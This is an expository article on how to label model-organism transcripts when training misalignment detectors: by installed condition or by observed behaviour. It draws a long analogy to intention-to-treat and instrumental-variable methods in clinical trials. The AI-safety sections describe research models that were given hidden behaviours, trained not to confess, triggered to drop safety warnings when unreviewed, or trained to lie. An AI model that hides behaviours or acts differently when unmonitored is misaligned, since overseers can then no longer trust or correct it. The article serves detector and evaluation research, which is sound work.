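# Labelling model organisms by installed intent or by realized behaviour in detector training

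## The two labels and the detectors that learn from them

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately given a misaligned behaviour, meaning one that its developers and users would not want, so that they can study it. One main use of model organisms is to train and test detectors, which are methods that score a transcript or a whole model for misalignment. A detector may work from the text or from the model's activations, the internal numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Because researchers know which behaviour they gave the model, they can check whether the detector finds it. But the behaviour often appears in only some of the model's outputs, which makes it less clear which examples should count as positive.

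Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to favour Italian dishes whenever the conversation turned to food, as a harmless stand-in for a harmful preference. One of these model organisms, built on Google's Gemma 3 1B, showed the preference in 10.3% of its responses to 435 prompts about food, compared with 2.8% before this training. So about 45 of the organism's transcripts contain the behaviour and about 390 do not. Anyone who builds a detector from this organism has to decide how to label those 390 or else discard nine tenths of the data. They could be labelled positive because they came from a model with the installed preference, or negative because the preference does not appear in them.

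### Terms and measures

A control is the same model, or the same prompt, without the installed behaviour. A judge is a person or a model that reads a transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. For the Italian-food organism, the judge was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Szablewski and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the labels on 500 test examples.

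A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a model's activations. A typical example is the detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a logistic regression on the activations at the model's middle layer. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The probe learns its weights only from labelled examples, so changing the labels generally changes the weights and what the probe measures.

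Three figures describe how well a detector performs. The true-positive rate is the share of positive examples that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative examples that it flags. Both depend on the threshold the user sets, above which a score raises a flag. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negatives above positives.

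These figures can't be interpreted until a positive is defined. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* treats deception as the positive class, so a flag on a truthful output is a false positive. If a detector flags one of the 390 transcripts in which the Italian-food organism recommended something else, such as a curry, the flag is a correct detection when the label records the training but a false positive when it records what the model wrote.

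### How a behaviour gets in, and what a label attaches to

The easiest way to install a behaviour is to ask for it in the prompt. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for deception probes are instruction pairs, in which the same statement follows an honest instruction and a deceptive one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives an example in which one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person, and the response to both is the same sentence about the blue whale. The two examples differ only in the instruction, so the label can only record which instruction was given.

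A second method is to train the model to misbehave when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a model to leave out warnings about obvious dangers when its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) indicates that responses go to the user without review. The model gives the warnings under any other system prompt. As a control, they trained a second model to warn in every case.

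Researchers can also train a behaviour into the weights, the network's permanent parameters, without planting an artificial cue. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a foreign state. Some learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that has the behaviour. The researchers then trained all 56 not to confess. The boundary with triggered organisms is not sharp, because a trigger also depends on the weights. In practice, the kinds of organism differ in what a researcher must remove to obtain a control, which may be a sentence of instruction, a cue in the prompt, or the training itself. Removing the training means going back to an earlier copy of the model.

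How a behaviour is installed tends to determine what the label attaches to. In AuditBench, it attaches to the whole model. An auditing agent converses with one of the 56 models and must name its hidden behaviour, so individual responses have no labels of their own for this task. When an instruction or a trigger installs the behaviour, the label attaches to the prompt, and every response to that prompt inherits it. A label can also attach to an individual transcript, which somebody must then read. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that act through software tools, annotators judge the complete record of a task and label it deceptive only if the log of the model's actions establishes that the model told the user something materially misleading. They don't count a failed task or a tool error alone as deception.

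A single trial can carry several labels, and it is easy to train a detector on one while believing it was trained on another. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For each trial, Jayabahu records the true bit, the answer the task prescribes, the code letter that stands for that answer, and the answer the model gives. Only the last depends on what the model does. The prescribed answer stays the same even when the model ignores it, and as Jayabahu points out, it measures neither the model's output nor its intent.

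### Installed and expressed

Two variables are enough to state the problem. Let Z be the installed condition: Z = 1 if the researchers put the behaviour in, by instruction, trigger or training, and Z = 0 for a control. Let D be the realized behaviour: D = 1 if the behaviour occurred in a given transcript and D = 0 if it did not. The expression rates connect them:

p1 = P(D = 1 | Z = 1) and p0 = P(D = 1 | Z = 0).

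p1 is the share of transcripts that show the behaviour where it is installed, and p0 is the share that show it where it is not.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) already use p1 and p0 under other names in *How to train your model organism*. They define a target-behaviour rate, the fraction of prompts containing the trigger for which the response shows the behaviour, which is p1. They then compute the same rate on matching prompts with the trigger removed, which is p0. They ask for both because a model that shows the behaviour with or without the trigger would also have a high p1.

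The value of p0 depends on the choice of control. The untrained Gemma model favours Italian food in 2.8% of its answers to food prompts. The trained organism does so in 0.1% of its answers to 1,000 general prompts. Either figure could be called the rate when the behaviour is "off", but p0 here is 2.8%, because only that control keeps the prompts fixed and varies whether the behaviour was installed.

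The following table applies the rates to 435 transcripts from the organism and 435 from the untrained model. The names in the cells are for convenience.

| | Behaviour occurred (D = 1) | Behaviour did not occur (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Installed (Z = 1)** | Expressed: the organism favours Italian food (about 45) | Silent: the organism answers like an ordinary model (about 390) |
| **Not installed (Z = 0)** | Spontaneous: the untrained model favours Italian food anyway (about 12) | Clean: the untrained model answers normally (about 423) |

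The two labels agree on the expressed and the clean transcripts. They conflict on the silent and the spontaneous ones, which make up 402 of the 870 transcripts (46%). When the organism and the control supply equal numbers of transcripts, the share in conflict is (1 − p1 + p0)/2. This is zero only if the organism always misbehaves and the control never does.

Real organisms vary widely between those extremes. Szablewski and colleagues used the same training recipe to make a Gemma model that brings up submarines in military contexts. It does so in 72.2% of its responses, but the untrained model already does so in 15.2%. The two labels therefore conflict on about 21% of transcripts, and more than a third of those conflicts are spontaneous cases, where the untrained model brought up submarines.

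### Three questions a detector may answer

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether it has the behaviour at all, even if the behaviour appears only in situations nobody has tested. An operator deciding whether to block an action wants to know whether the behaviour has occurred in the current transcript. An investigator who has found a misleading statement may want to know whether the model meant to mislead, because deliberate deception is more likely than a mistake to recur, and to be better hidden when it does.

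Z is evidence about whether a model carries a behaviour, but it only records what the researchers did, and installation can fail. Kane and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench organisms before using them, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it and clearly more often than the untrained model. Six failed, including the secret-loyalty and flattery models. Failing this check doesn't prove that the training had no effect. The Italian-food organism would fail because it shows its behaviour only 10.3% of the time, yet that rate is more than four standard errors above the untrained model's. Z = 1 is therefore good evidence that a model carries a behaviour where p1 is reliably above p0, and weak evidence elsewhere.

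D settles the operator's question almost by definition, apart from the judge's mistakes, but it is a poor guide to the other question. Of the 813 transcripts in the table with D = 0, 390 (48%) came from the organism. A reader who started from even odds on which model wrote a transcript would therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that it contained no sign of the behaviour.

Neither variable records whether the model intended to deceive. Researchers who use labels like D tend to acknowledge this. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) defines its labels by what an agent observably does, and cautions that the signals it finds in activations therefore predict behaviour and are not direct evidence of deceptive intent. *AgentDecept* likewise makes no claim about an agent's subjective intent. Z is easier to mistake for a record of the model's intent because the researchers certainly intended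 something, but their intention is not the model's. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex with no sense that they are false.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) develop this worry into a general argument in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To test a detector for it, one needs examples of both deception and honesty that one can label confidently. Labelling an example deceptive makes a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, and they argue that the examples now available don't establish what those are.

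One reason is that a conditioned response can look like a plan. Other researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehave when a certain phrase appears, and these may be executing a conditioned response rather than scheming. Finding out would require testing the model in similar situations where a scheming model would act differently from one with a conditioned response. Role-play is another difficulty. When a test prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, the model gave the President a false assurance, but it included stage directions about its posture and voice, as a fiction writer would. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Gemini models that are told they are Qwen, a rival company's model, hold to this so firmly that Smith and colleagues think the prompt has changed their belief, in which case the false statement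 is honest.

Smith and colleagues argue that training does not get around these problems, even though researchers choose the training data, because ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does and need not change what it believes. Researchers who try to implant a belief directly must still check whether the model adopted it, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Cooney and colleagues partly address this with 13 organisms whose written reasoning states the hidden belief and whose replies then deny it. They acknowledge that this approach is circular, because verifying that a model holds the contrary belief already means detecting the lie in at least one setting. A collection built this way can therefore contain only lies that are detectable somewhere.

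Probes in particular face a further obstacle. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Angelou and Smith observe that calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and desires, whereas a probe measures part of its internal mechanism. There may be no single internal variable that corresponds to that description.

The argument leaves open whether detectors of strategic deception work. Smith and colleagues allow that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to serious ones, but they object that nobody could currently tell whether it had. The argument also doesn't cast doubt on Z, which is a matter of record, or on D, as long as the definition of the behaviour mentions no mental states. A judge can decide whether a reply recommends lasagne without a theory of what the model believes. But if the behaviour is lying, and lying means asserting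 what one believes to be false, then D also depends on what the model believes, and a judge can't settle that from the text alone. In either case, a high score against Z or D doesn't justify concluding that the detector recognises intent.

Medical statisticians face the choice between Z and D in clinical trials, where some patients never take the treatment they were assigned. Assignment corresponds to Z, treatment taken corresponds to D, and the organism's silent transcripts correspond to the patients who didn't take their assigned treatment. Intention-to-treat analysis compares patients by assignment, whether or not they took the treatment, while its alternatives regroup or exclude patients according to what they took.

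## How trials compare patients who did not take their treatment

Patients in a randomized trial don't always take the treatment they were assigned. Joseph Bell faced this problem in a whooping cough vaccine trial he reported in 1941. Families could refuse the vaccine he offered or get another one elsewhere. Bell compared the two groups he had drawn at random, regardless of which children had received the vaccine, because he knew no way to regroup them "without destroying the randomness of the selection". Curt Furberg recounts the trial in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* (2009) as an early example of intention-to-treat analysis.

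### Three comparisons

As before, Z is the patient's assignment (1 for the drug, 0 for the control, often a placebo) and D is whether the patient took the drug. Y is the outcome, such as death within five years. For a detector, Y is the score. E[Y | Z = 1] is the average outcome among patients assigned to the drug.

In symbols, the intention-to-treat comparison is

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

The result is the difference that prescribing the drug makes, given how the patients in that trial then behaved. As-treated analysis ignores assignment and compares patients by what they took:

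E[Y | D = 1] − E[Y | D = 0]

This shows how people who took the drug fared relative to everyone who did not. Per-protocol analysis keeps only the patients who followed their assignment:

E[Y | Z = 1, D = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0, D = 0]

A per-protocol analysis aims to measure what the drug does for people who take it as directed. It excludes patients whose assigned treatment (Z) differs from the treatment they took (D). These patients correspond to the silent and spontaneous transcripts.

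A simple model shows why randomization protects only the intention-to-treat comparison. Suppose that each patient's outcome is Y = βD + U. Here β is the effect of taking the drug, and U stands for everything else that affects the outcome, such as age, heart damage and smoking. Because chance alone decides who gets which assignment, the average of U is the same in both arms, apart from sampling error. It therefore cancels, and

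intention-to-treat difference = β(p1 − p0),

where p1 and p0, like an organism's expression rates, are the shares with D = 1 in the drug arm and the control arm.

Nothing makes U cancel in the as-treated comparison, because patients choose D for themselves:

as-treated difference = β + (E[U | D = 1] − E[U | D = 0]).

The term in brackets is confounding, a difference between the people compared that the analysis counts as an effect of the drug. The per-protocol difference contains a similar term, because that analysis keeps or excludes patients based on what they did after randomization. Bowden, Bornkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting Instrumental Variable methods for causal inference to the Estimand Framework*, derive the same bias for the as-treated analysis and point out that when the drug has no effect (β = 0), the intention-to-treat difference is zero but the as-treated difference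 is entirely confounding.

### The Coronary Drug Project

The best-known demonstration of this bias comes from the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that enrolled 8,341 male heart attack survivors between 1966 and 1969. It tested clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood, among other drugs, against placebo. Neither the men nor their doctors knew which treatment each man was receiving. After five years, 20.0% of the 1,103 men in the clofibrate arm had died, compared with 20.9% of the 2,789 in the placebo arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

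Many of the men had not taken all their capsules, however. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, 33.5% of the clofibrate arm and 32.7% of the placebo arm took less than 80% of what their doctors had prescribed. Perhaps clofibrate worked and the poor adherers had hidden its benefit. In 1980 the trial's investigators published a comparison of good and poor adherers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, reproduce the five-year mortality figures, with 95% confidence intervals:

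| Arm | Took less than 80% | Took at least 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 24.6% (20.1 to 29.1) | 15.0% (12.5 to 17.5) | 9.6 points |
| Placebo | 28.2% (25.3 to 31.1) | 15.1% (13.5 to 16.7) | 13.1 points |

In the clofibrate arm, the death rate was more than a third lower among men who took their capsules faithfully than among those who did not. This isn't evidence that the drug prevented those deaths, because the gap was even larger in the placebo arm, where the capsules contained no drug. Men who took their capsules faithfully must have differed from the others in some way that affected their survival. The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, including earlier heart attacks, blood pressure and smoking, but the placebo gap shrank only to 9.4 points.

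We can use these figures to work out what each analysis would have concluded about clofibrate. They cover slightly fewer men than the full trial, so overall mortality comes to 18.2% in the clofibrate arm and 19.4% in the placebo arm, an intention-to-treat difference of 1.2 points in the drug's favour. An as-treated analysis would count men as having taken the drug if they took at least 80% of their clofibrate. Mortality was 15.0% among these men and about 20.0% among everyone else, meaning the poor clofibrate adherers and the whole placebo arm, so the drug would appear to prevent a quarter of deaths.

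The per-protocol comparison of good adherers in both arms gives 15.0% against 15.1%, almost no difference. This comparison is fair only if adherence selected similar men in each arm. That is plausible for clofibrate, since the men didn't know which capsules they had and the same share of each arm adhered poorly. It is much less plausible for the trial's high-dose estrogen arm, where the drug had serious side effects and, as Furberg reports in the James Lind Library commentary, there were twice as many poor adherers as in the placebo arm. The men who kept taking estrogen were those who could tolerate it, and there is no obvious way to identify comparable men in the placebo arm.

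Other trials have found the same pattern. In the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study, mortality among good adherers was 6.1% on aspirin and 5.1% on placebo, while among poor adherers it was 21.9% and 22.0%. Furberg also cites a meta-analysis in which good adherence to placebo was associated with about 44% lower odds of death, almost exactly the same as for good adherence to drugs. The pattern extends beyond heart disease. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes an analysis of women on placebo in which poor adherers had twice the rate of hip fracture and 1.67 times the rate of death from cancer. Another study linked better adherence to better outcomes for car and workplace accidents. There are exceptions, including the estrogen arm, where Furberg reports no such association.

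Most of these results may arise because people who take their pills also look after themselves in other ways, or because people who are becoming seriously ill stop taking pills. Either way, patients who took their treatment differ from those who did not in ways that the treatment did not cause. Transcripts in which a model organism shows its installed behaviour may likewise differ from its other transcripts in unrelated ways, such as the kind of meal the user asked about. A detector trained on realized behaviour could learn those differences instead of the behaviour.

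### How far adjustment removes the gap

The 1980 result convinced many trialists that no adjustment could make adherers and non-adherers comparable. Adjusting for 40 characteristics had not been enough in a trial with careful records, so they saw little reason to expect success in any other. Murray and Hernán reopened the question using a copy of the data that the trial's chief statistician had kept after the official tapes became corrupted. The placebo arm is a good test because placebo capsules should not affect mortality. An analysis that fully corrects for the differences between patients should therefore find no mortality gap between adherers and non-adherers in that arm.

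Murray and Hernán first found a problem in how the original analysis measured adherence. When a man missed a clinic visit, the investigators recorded his adherence for that period as zero. But men who had missed their previous visit were dying at 1.8 times the rate of those who had attended, so the rule moved men who were close to death into the poor-adherence group, whether or not they had been taking their capsules. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward each man's adherence from the last visit he attended, and stopped following men who missed several visits in a row.

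The larger change was to adjust for what happened after randomization. A man might enter the trial in fair health, develop heart failure in the third year, stop taking his capsules and die in the fourth. Adjusting only for his health at the start of the trial would miss the reason he stopped. Adding his later health to an ordinary regression isn't enough either, because health changes along with adherence throughout the trial. Murray and Hernán used inverse probability weighting, a method that did not exist in 1980. For each visit, a model estimates how likely each man was, given his medical history, to adhere as he did. Men who did something unlikely for their history receive more weight, so a man who kept taking his capsules after developing heart failure also represents similar men who stopped. In the reweighted data, adherence should no longer be related to any of the health measures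 in the model.

The following table gives the mortality gap between poor and good adherers to placebo, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the reanalyses:

| Analysis | Unadjusted | Adjusted for health at the start | Also adjusted for later health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1980 | 13.1 | 9.4 | Not possible then |
| Reanalysis, 2016 | 11.0 (6.5 to 15.6) | 7.0 (2.7 to 11.2) | 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0) |
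| Reanalysis, 2018 | 9.6 (−7.0 to 28.9) | 1.5 (−11.0 to 16.4) | 0.01 (−12.2 to 13.2) |

The 2016 reanalysis removed most of the gap, though its interval still includes differences of up to 7 points. The drop from 7.0 to 2.5 also suggests that declining health during the trial explains much of the original finding.

*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) is the source of the last row. It accounted for when each man died and compared taking at least 80% of the capsules throughout with never doing so. Four alternative models gave fully adjusted gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points. These estimates agree with the earlier result but add little independent support, because the intervals are so wide that even the unadjusted gap is compatible with zero. Murray and Hernán also note that the test assumes placebo has no effect on the outcome. This assumption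 is reasonable for death but less so for pain, which may ease because a patient believes in the pill.

### The dispute over intention-to-treat

Success in the placebo arm matters because intention-to-treat analysis has drawbacks, one of which is dilution. In the model above, the intention-to-treat difference is β multiplied by p1 − p0, so if half the drug arm takes the drug and nobody in the control arm does, the measured difference is half the drug's effect. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) describes a trial of breathing machines for pregnant women with sleep apnoea, in which only about 33% of the women assigned a machine used it as directed. Diastolic blood pressure fell by 2.2 mmHg in the intention-to-treat analysis and by 3.2 mmHg in the per-protocol analysis. We can't tell from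 these two figures alone whether the larger one is closer to what the machine does for women who use it, or whether those women were healthier to begin with.

Dilution is more worrying when the effect is harmful. Suppose a drug causes strokes in 2% of the people who take it, and half the patients in the drug arm stop before it can cause one. The trial will show an excess of one percentage point. Detecting this smaller excess would take about four times as many patients, because the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect. An investigator could then report no significant harm from a drug that is dangerous for people who keep taking it. Murray and Hernán say that an analysis biased towards no effect is misleading in a trial designed to find harm. Trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one have a similar problem, because patients in both arms who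 switch to the same third treatment will make the two drugs look alike.

The result also depends on adherence in that trial. A drug that 90% of patients take in one trial and 45% take in another will appear twice as effective in the first, even if it does the same thing in the body. A patient who fully intends to take the drug learns little from either result. Keene, Wright and Fletcher (2025), in *Commentary on Fleming et al*, add that if a patient stops an ineffective treatment and recovers on a different one, intention-to-treat analysis counts the recovery in favour of the treatment that failed.

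The paper they were answering, *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* (2025), is the most thorough recent defence of intention-to-treat. Fleming, Carroll and colleagues, three of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration, argue that doctors and patients decide whether to start a treatment before anyone knows who will stop taking it. The effect that matters for that decision is therefore the effect of prescribing the drug, including what happens to those who stop.

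They also show how a harmful drug can appear beneficial. In their example, 75% of patients are vigorous and 25% are frail, but doctors can't tell them apart at the start. The drug does nothing for the vigorous patients and harms the frail ones, who promptly stop taking it. Suppose that without the drug, 10% of vigorous patients and 40% of frail patients have a bad outcome. The rate in the control arm is then 17.5%. If the analysis includes only patients still on treatment, the drug arm contains only vigorous patients and has a rate of 10%, so the drug appears to prevent more than two fifths of bad outcomes.

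Such selection occurred in EXSCEL, a diabetes trial that compared exenatide with placebo. Patients who stopped their assigned treatment had roughly five to ten times the rate of major cardiovascular events in the next 30 days as patients who continued. Fleming and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this bias is equal in both arms and cancels out. In the exenatide arm, patients who stopped and later started an openly prescribed drug of the same class had ten times the event rate of those who stayed on treatment. In the placebo arm, they had seven times the rate. Patients on placebo might switch because their blood sugar was poorly controlled. Exenatide would already have controlled blood sugar better, so a switch in that arm was more likely to be a sign of heart trouble.

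This is strong evidence against simply dropping the patients who stopped, a practice that Murray and Hernán reject as well. They distinguish the per-protocol effect, which is what would happen if everyone followed the protocol, from the naive per-protocol analysis that compares only those who did. The naive analysis is valid only if patients depart from the protocol essentially at random. An adjusted analysis can be valid under weaker conditions, but they are still demanding:

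- The investigators must have measured every important factor that influences both adherence and the outcome, including factors that arise during the trial.
- The models that relate those factors to adherence must be approximately right.
- For each kind of patient, some must have adhered and some must not have, or there is nobody to reweight.

Most trials collect too little information after randomization to meet the first condition. The Coronary Drug Project was an exception because it tracked 34 health measures over time. In a Norwegian trial of bowel cancer screening, people who declined the examination died at a higher rate than those who had it, even after adjustment for several factors. The adjustment did not include smoking, which may explain some of the difference. Adjustment that works in a placebo arm also may not work in a drug arm, where side effects can lead patients to stop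 for reasons that can't be observed in the placebo arm.

Intention-to-treat analysis also relies on assumptions. It requires every patient's outcome, but some patients leave the trial altogether. Keene and colleagues point out that someone must then guess how those patients fared on an unknown series of other treatments. Still, the two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Keene and colleagues agree that the main analysis of a pivotal trial should include every randomized patient and that intention-to-treat correctly estimates the effect of assignment. They dispute that this is always the effect people need to know.

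### Choosing the quantity before the analysis

Drug regulators now require investigators to settle that question first. In November 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for testing medicines, adopted guideline E9(R1), the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*. The addendum introduces the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect that a trial is meant to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments, the patients, the outcome and the figure that summarizes the comparison. Investigators choose it before they design the trial, and only then pick a method of analysis that can estimate it. The guideline warns against letting the available data and a familiar method determine the question.

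The description must also cover intercurrent events. These are events after treatment begins, such as stopping the drug or adding another one, that change what the outcome means or prevent anyone from measuring it. ICH distinguishes these from missing data. If a man stops taking clofibrate but still attends the clinic, the investigators know whether he survived. They have to decide whether his survival belongs in the comparison. The guideline offers five strategies, which the following table applies to patients who stop their treatment:

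| Strategy | What the investigators compare |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Everyone's outcome, whether or not they stopped |
| Hypothetical | The outcomes patients would have had if they had not stopped |
| Composite variable | A combined outcome in which stopping itself counts, for example as a failure |
| While on treatment | Outcomes up to the moment each patient stopped |
| Principal stratum | Outcomes only among patients who would stop, or would not stop, if assigned the drug |

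The choice can change the result considerably. If the Coronary Drug Project investigators had counted only deaths during treatment, they would have left out a man who became too ill to swallow his capsules and died a month later. Investigators who use the hypothetical strategy must also decide what "if they had not stopped" means. It could mean that patients kept taking a drug that was making them sick, or that the drug never made them sick. ICH considers such an effect poorly defined until the investigators specify which they mean.

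The treatment policy strategy corresponds to intention-to-treat, and the per-protocol effect is a hypothetical estimand. The as-treated comparison matches none of the five strategies. It mixes the effect of treatment with differences between patients, and ICH requires an estimand to separate the two. The guideline does not rank the strategies, though it says regulators may accept treatment policy more readily when nobody can reliably estimate a more relevant effect. *Is Intention to Treat Still the Gold Standard* finds that the British and German agencies that assess new treatments appear to disagree about how much weight intention-to-treat deserves.

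The principal stratum strategy differs from a naive per-protocol analysis, though both concern a subgroup defined by adherence. The naive analysis compares patients who kept taking the drug with patients who kept taking the placebo. As Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues (2021) explain in *Principal Stratum Strategy*, these may be different kinds of people, so a difference in their outcomes can't be attributed to the drug. A principal stratum contains patients who would behave in a given way under a given assignment, whichever assignment they actually received. Randomization still divides these patients between the two arms, so comparing them would be fair. But investigators can't directly identify the stratum, because a man in the placebo arm never shows whether he would have kept taking clofibrate. They therefore need further assumptions to estimate the effect within it.

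## Instrumental variables and principal strata

Random assignment still provides information about a treatment's effect when patients decide for themselves whether to take it. Statisticians extract this information with instrumental variables, a method economists have used since the 1920s. The method relies on an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment.

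*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) illustrates the method with sales of whiting at New York's Fulton fish market. Comparing expensive days with cheap ones does not show how buyers respond to price, because the price also rises on days when buyers want more fish. Storms at sea get around this problem because they make whiting scarcer, which raises its price, but presumably don't change how much people want to buy at any given price. Over 111 days, the log of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower in stormy weather and the log of the price was 0.34 higher. The ratio is about −1.1, so a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity buyers want by about 1.1%. A simple regression of quantity on price gives a cut of only 0.54%.

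In a randomized trial, assignment can serve as the instrument, and the calculation is the same ratio. But a treatment may help some patients more than others, so establishing which patients' effect the ratio measures takes more work.

### Four kinds of patient

Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin worked this out in 1996 by considering what each patient would do under both assignments. Let D(1) be 1 if the patient would take the treatment when assigned to it, and let D(0) be 1 if the patient would take it when assigned to the control arm. The two answers define four principal strata:

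| Stratum | If assigned to treatment, D(1) | If assigned to control, D(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliers | Take it | Do not take it |
| Never-takers | Do not take it | Do not take it |
| Always-takers | Take it | Take it |
| Defiers | Do not take it | Take it |

A trial shows whether each patient takes the treatment in their assigned arm, but not whether they would have taken it in the other arm. If there are no defiers, someone in the treatment arm who takes the treatment is either a complier or an always-taker, and someone in the control arm who does not take it is either a complier or a never-taker. A per-protocol analysis compares these two mixtures, so it is biased when always-takers and never-takers differ from compliers in ways that affect the outcome.

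A flu vaccination trial that Imbens reanalyses contains all these groups. The researchers sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. Z is the letter, D is the vaccine and Y is whether the patient later went to hospital for a flu-related reason. Among the 2,861 patients, 18.9% of those whose doctors received no letter had the vaccine, compared with 30.8% of those whose doctors received one. If no letter put anyone off vaccination, 18.9% of the patients were always-takers, 69.2% were never-takers, and the remaining 11.9% were compliers.

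### Deriving the complier effect

Let π_c, π_n, π_a and π_d be the shares of the four strata, and let τ_c, τ_n, τ_a and τ_d be the average effect of assignment on the outcome within each. Randomization gives both arms the same mix of strata, apart from chance, so the intention-to-treat difference is a weighted average:

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = π_cτ_c + π_nτ_n + π_aτ_a + π_dτ_d

Under the exclusion restriction, assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment taken. Assignment doesn't change whether never-takers and always-takers take the treatment, so τ_n and τ_a are zero. Compliers take the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise, so τ_c is the effect of the treatment itself.

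Monotonicity is the assumption that there are no defiers. It removes the last term and leaves π_cτ_c. It also lets us count the compliers. In the treatment arm, compliers and always-takers take the treatment, so p1 = π_c + π_a. In the control arm only always-takers do, so p0 = π_a. Subtracting gives p1 − p0 = π_c. As long as assignment changes uptake at all, a condition called relevance, we can divide by this difference:

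complier effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (p1 − p0)

The derivation also takes for granted that one patient's assignment does not affect another patient's outcome.

In the flu trial, 7.8% of patients in the letter group went to hospital, compared with 9.3% of the others. Dividing the difference of 1.5 percentage points by 0.119 suggests that the vaccine lowered compliers' risk by 12.5 points. But the standard error is 9.0 points, so the trial does not show that the vaccine worked.

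The calculation is simpler when nobody in the control arm can get the treatment. Then p0 is zero, there can be no defiers, and anyone who takes the treatment in the treatment arm is a complier. The complier effect is the intention-to-treat difference divided by p1, a result Howard Bloom published in 1984.

If people in both arms can get the treatment, monotonicity must be justified. Suppose 30% of patients are compliers, for whom the treatment adds 2 points to a health score, and 10% are defiers, for whom it adds 8. The defiers take the treatment only in the control arm, so their gain is subtracted from the estimated effect. The ratio is (0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 8) / (0.3 − 0.1) = −1, which makes the treatment look harmful even though it helps both groups. With only 1% defiers, the ratio would be 1.8, close to the compliers' true gain.

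Imbens considers monotonicity plausible where the instrument is an incentive, since few people would refuse a vaccine because their doctor had encouraged it. He is more doubtful about studies that use the random assignment of court cases to judges to estimate the effect of prison on reoffending. In those studies, monotonicity means that the stricter judge would jail every defendant whom the more lenient judge would jail, but each judge can easily jail some defendants whom the other would release.

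### The vitamin A trial

A trial in Aceh, at the northern end of Sumatra in Indonesia, shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Researchers assigned villages at random either to receive vitamin A supplements for their children or not to receive them. About a fifth of the children in the supplement villages did not take the vitamin, either because they had no access to it or because they or their families chose not to. No child in the control villages received it. Alfred Sommer and Scott Zeger analysed the results in 1991, and Imbens and Rubin returned to them in 1997. Lee, Feller and Rabe-Hesketh (2023), in *Instrumental Variables Analysis of Randomized Experiments with One-Sided Noncompliance*, reproduce the counts:

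| Group | Children | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement villages, took vitamin A | 9,675 | 12 | 1.24 |
| Supplement villages, did not take it | 2,419 | 34 | 14.06 |
| Supplement villages, all children | 12,094 | 46 | 3.80 |
| Control villages | 11,588 | 74 | 6.39 |

From these counts we can calculate all four estimates. Differences come from unrounded rates.

| Analysis | Deaths per 1,000 without vitamin A | Deaths per 1,000 with vitamin A | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
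|---|---|---|---|
| As-treated | 7.71 | 1.24 | 6.47 |
| Per-protocol | 6.39 | 1.24 | 5.15 |
| Intention-to-treat | 6.39 (not offered) | 3.80 (offered) | 2.58 |
| Complier effect | 4.47 | 1.24 | 3.23 |

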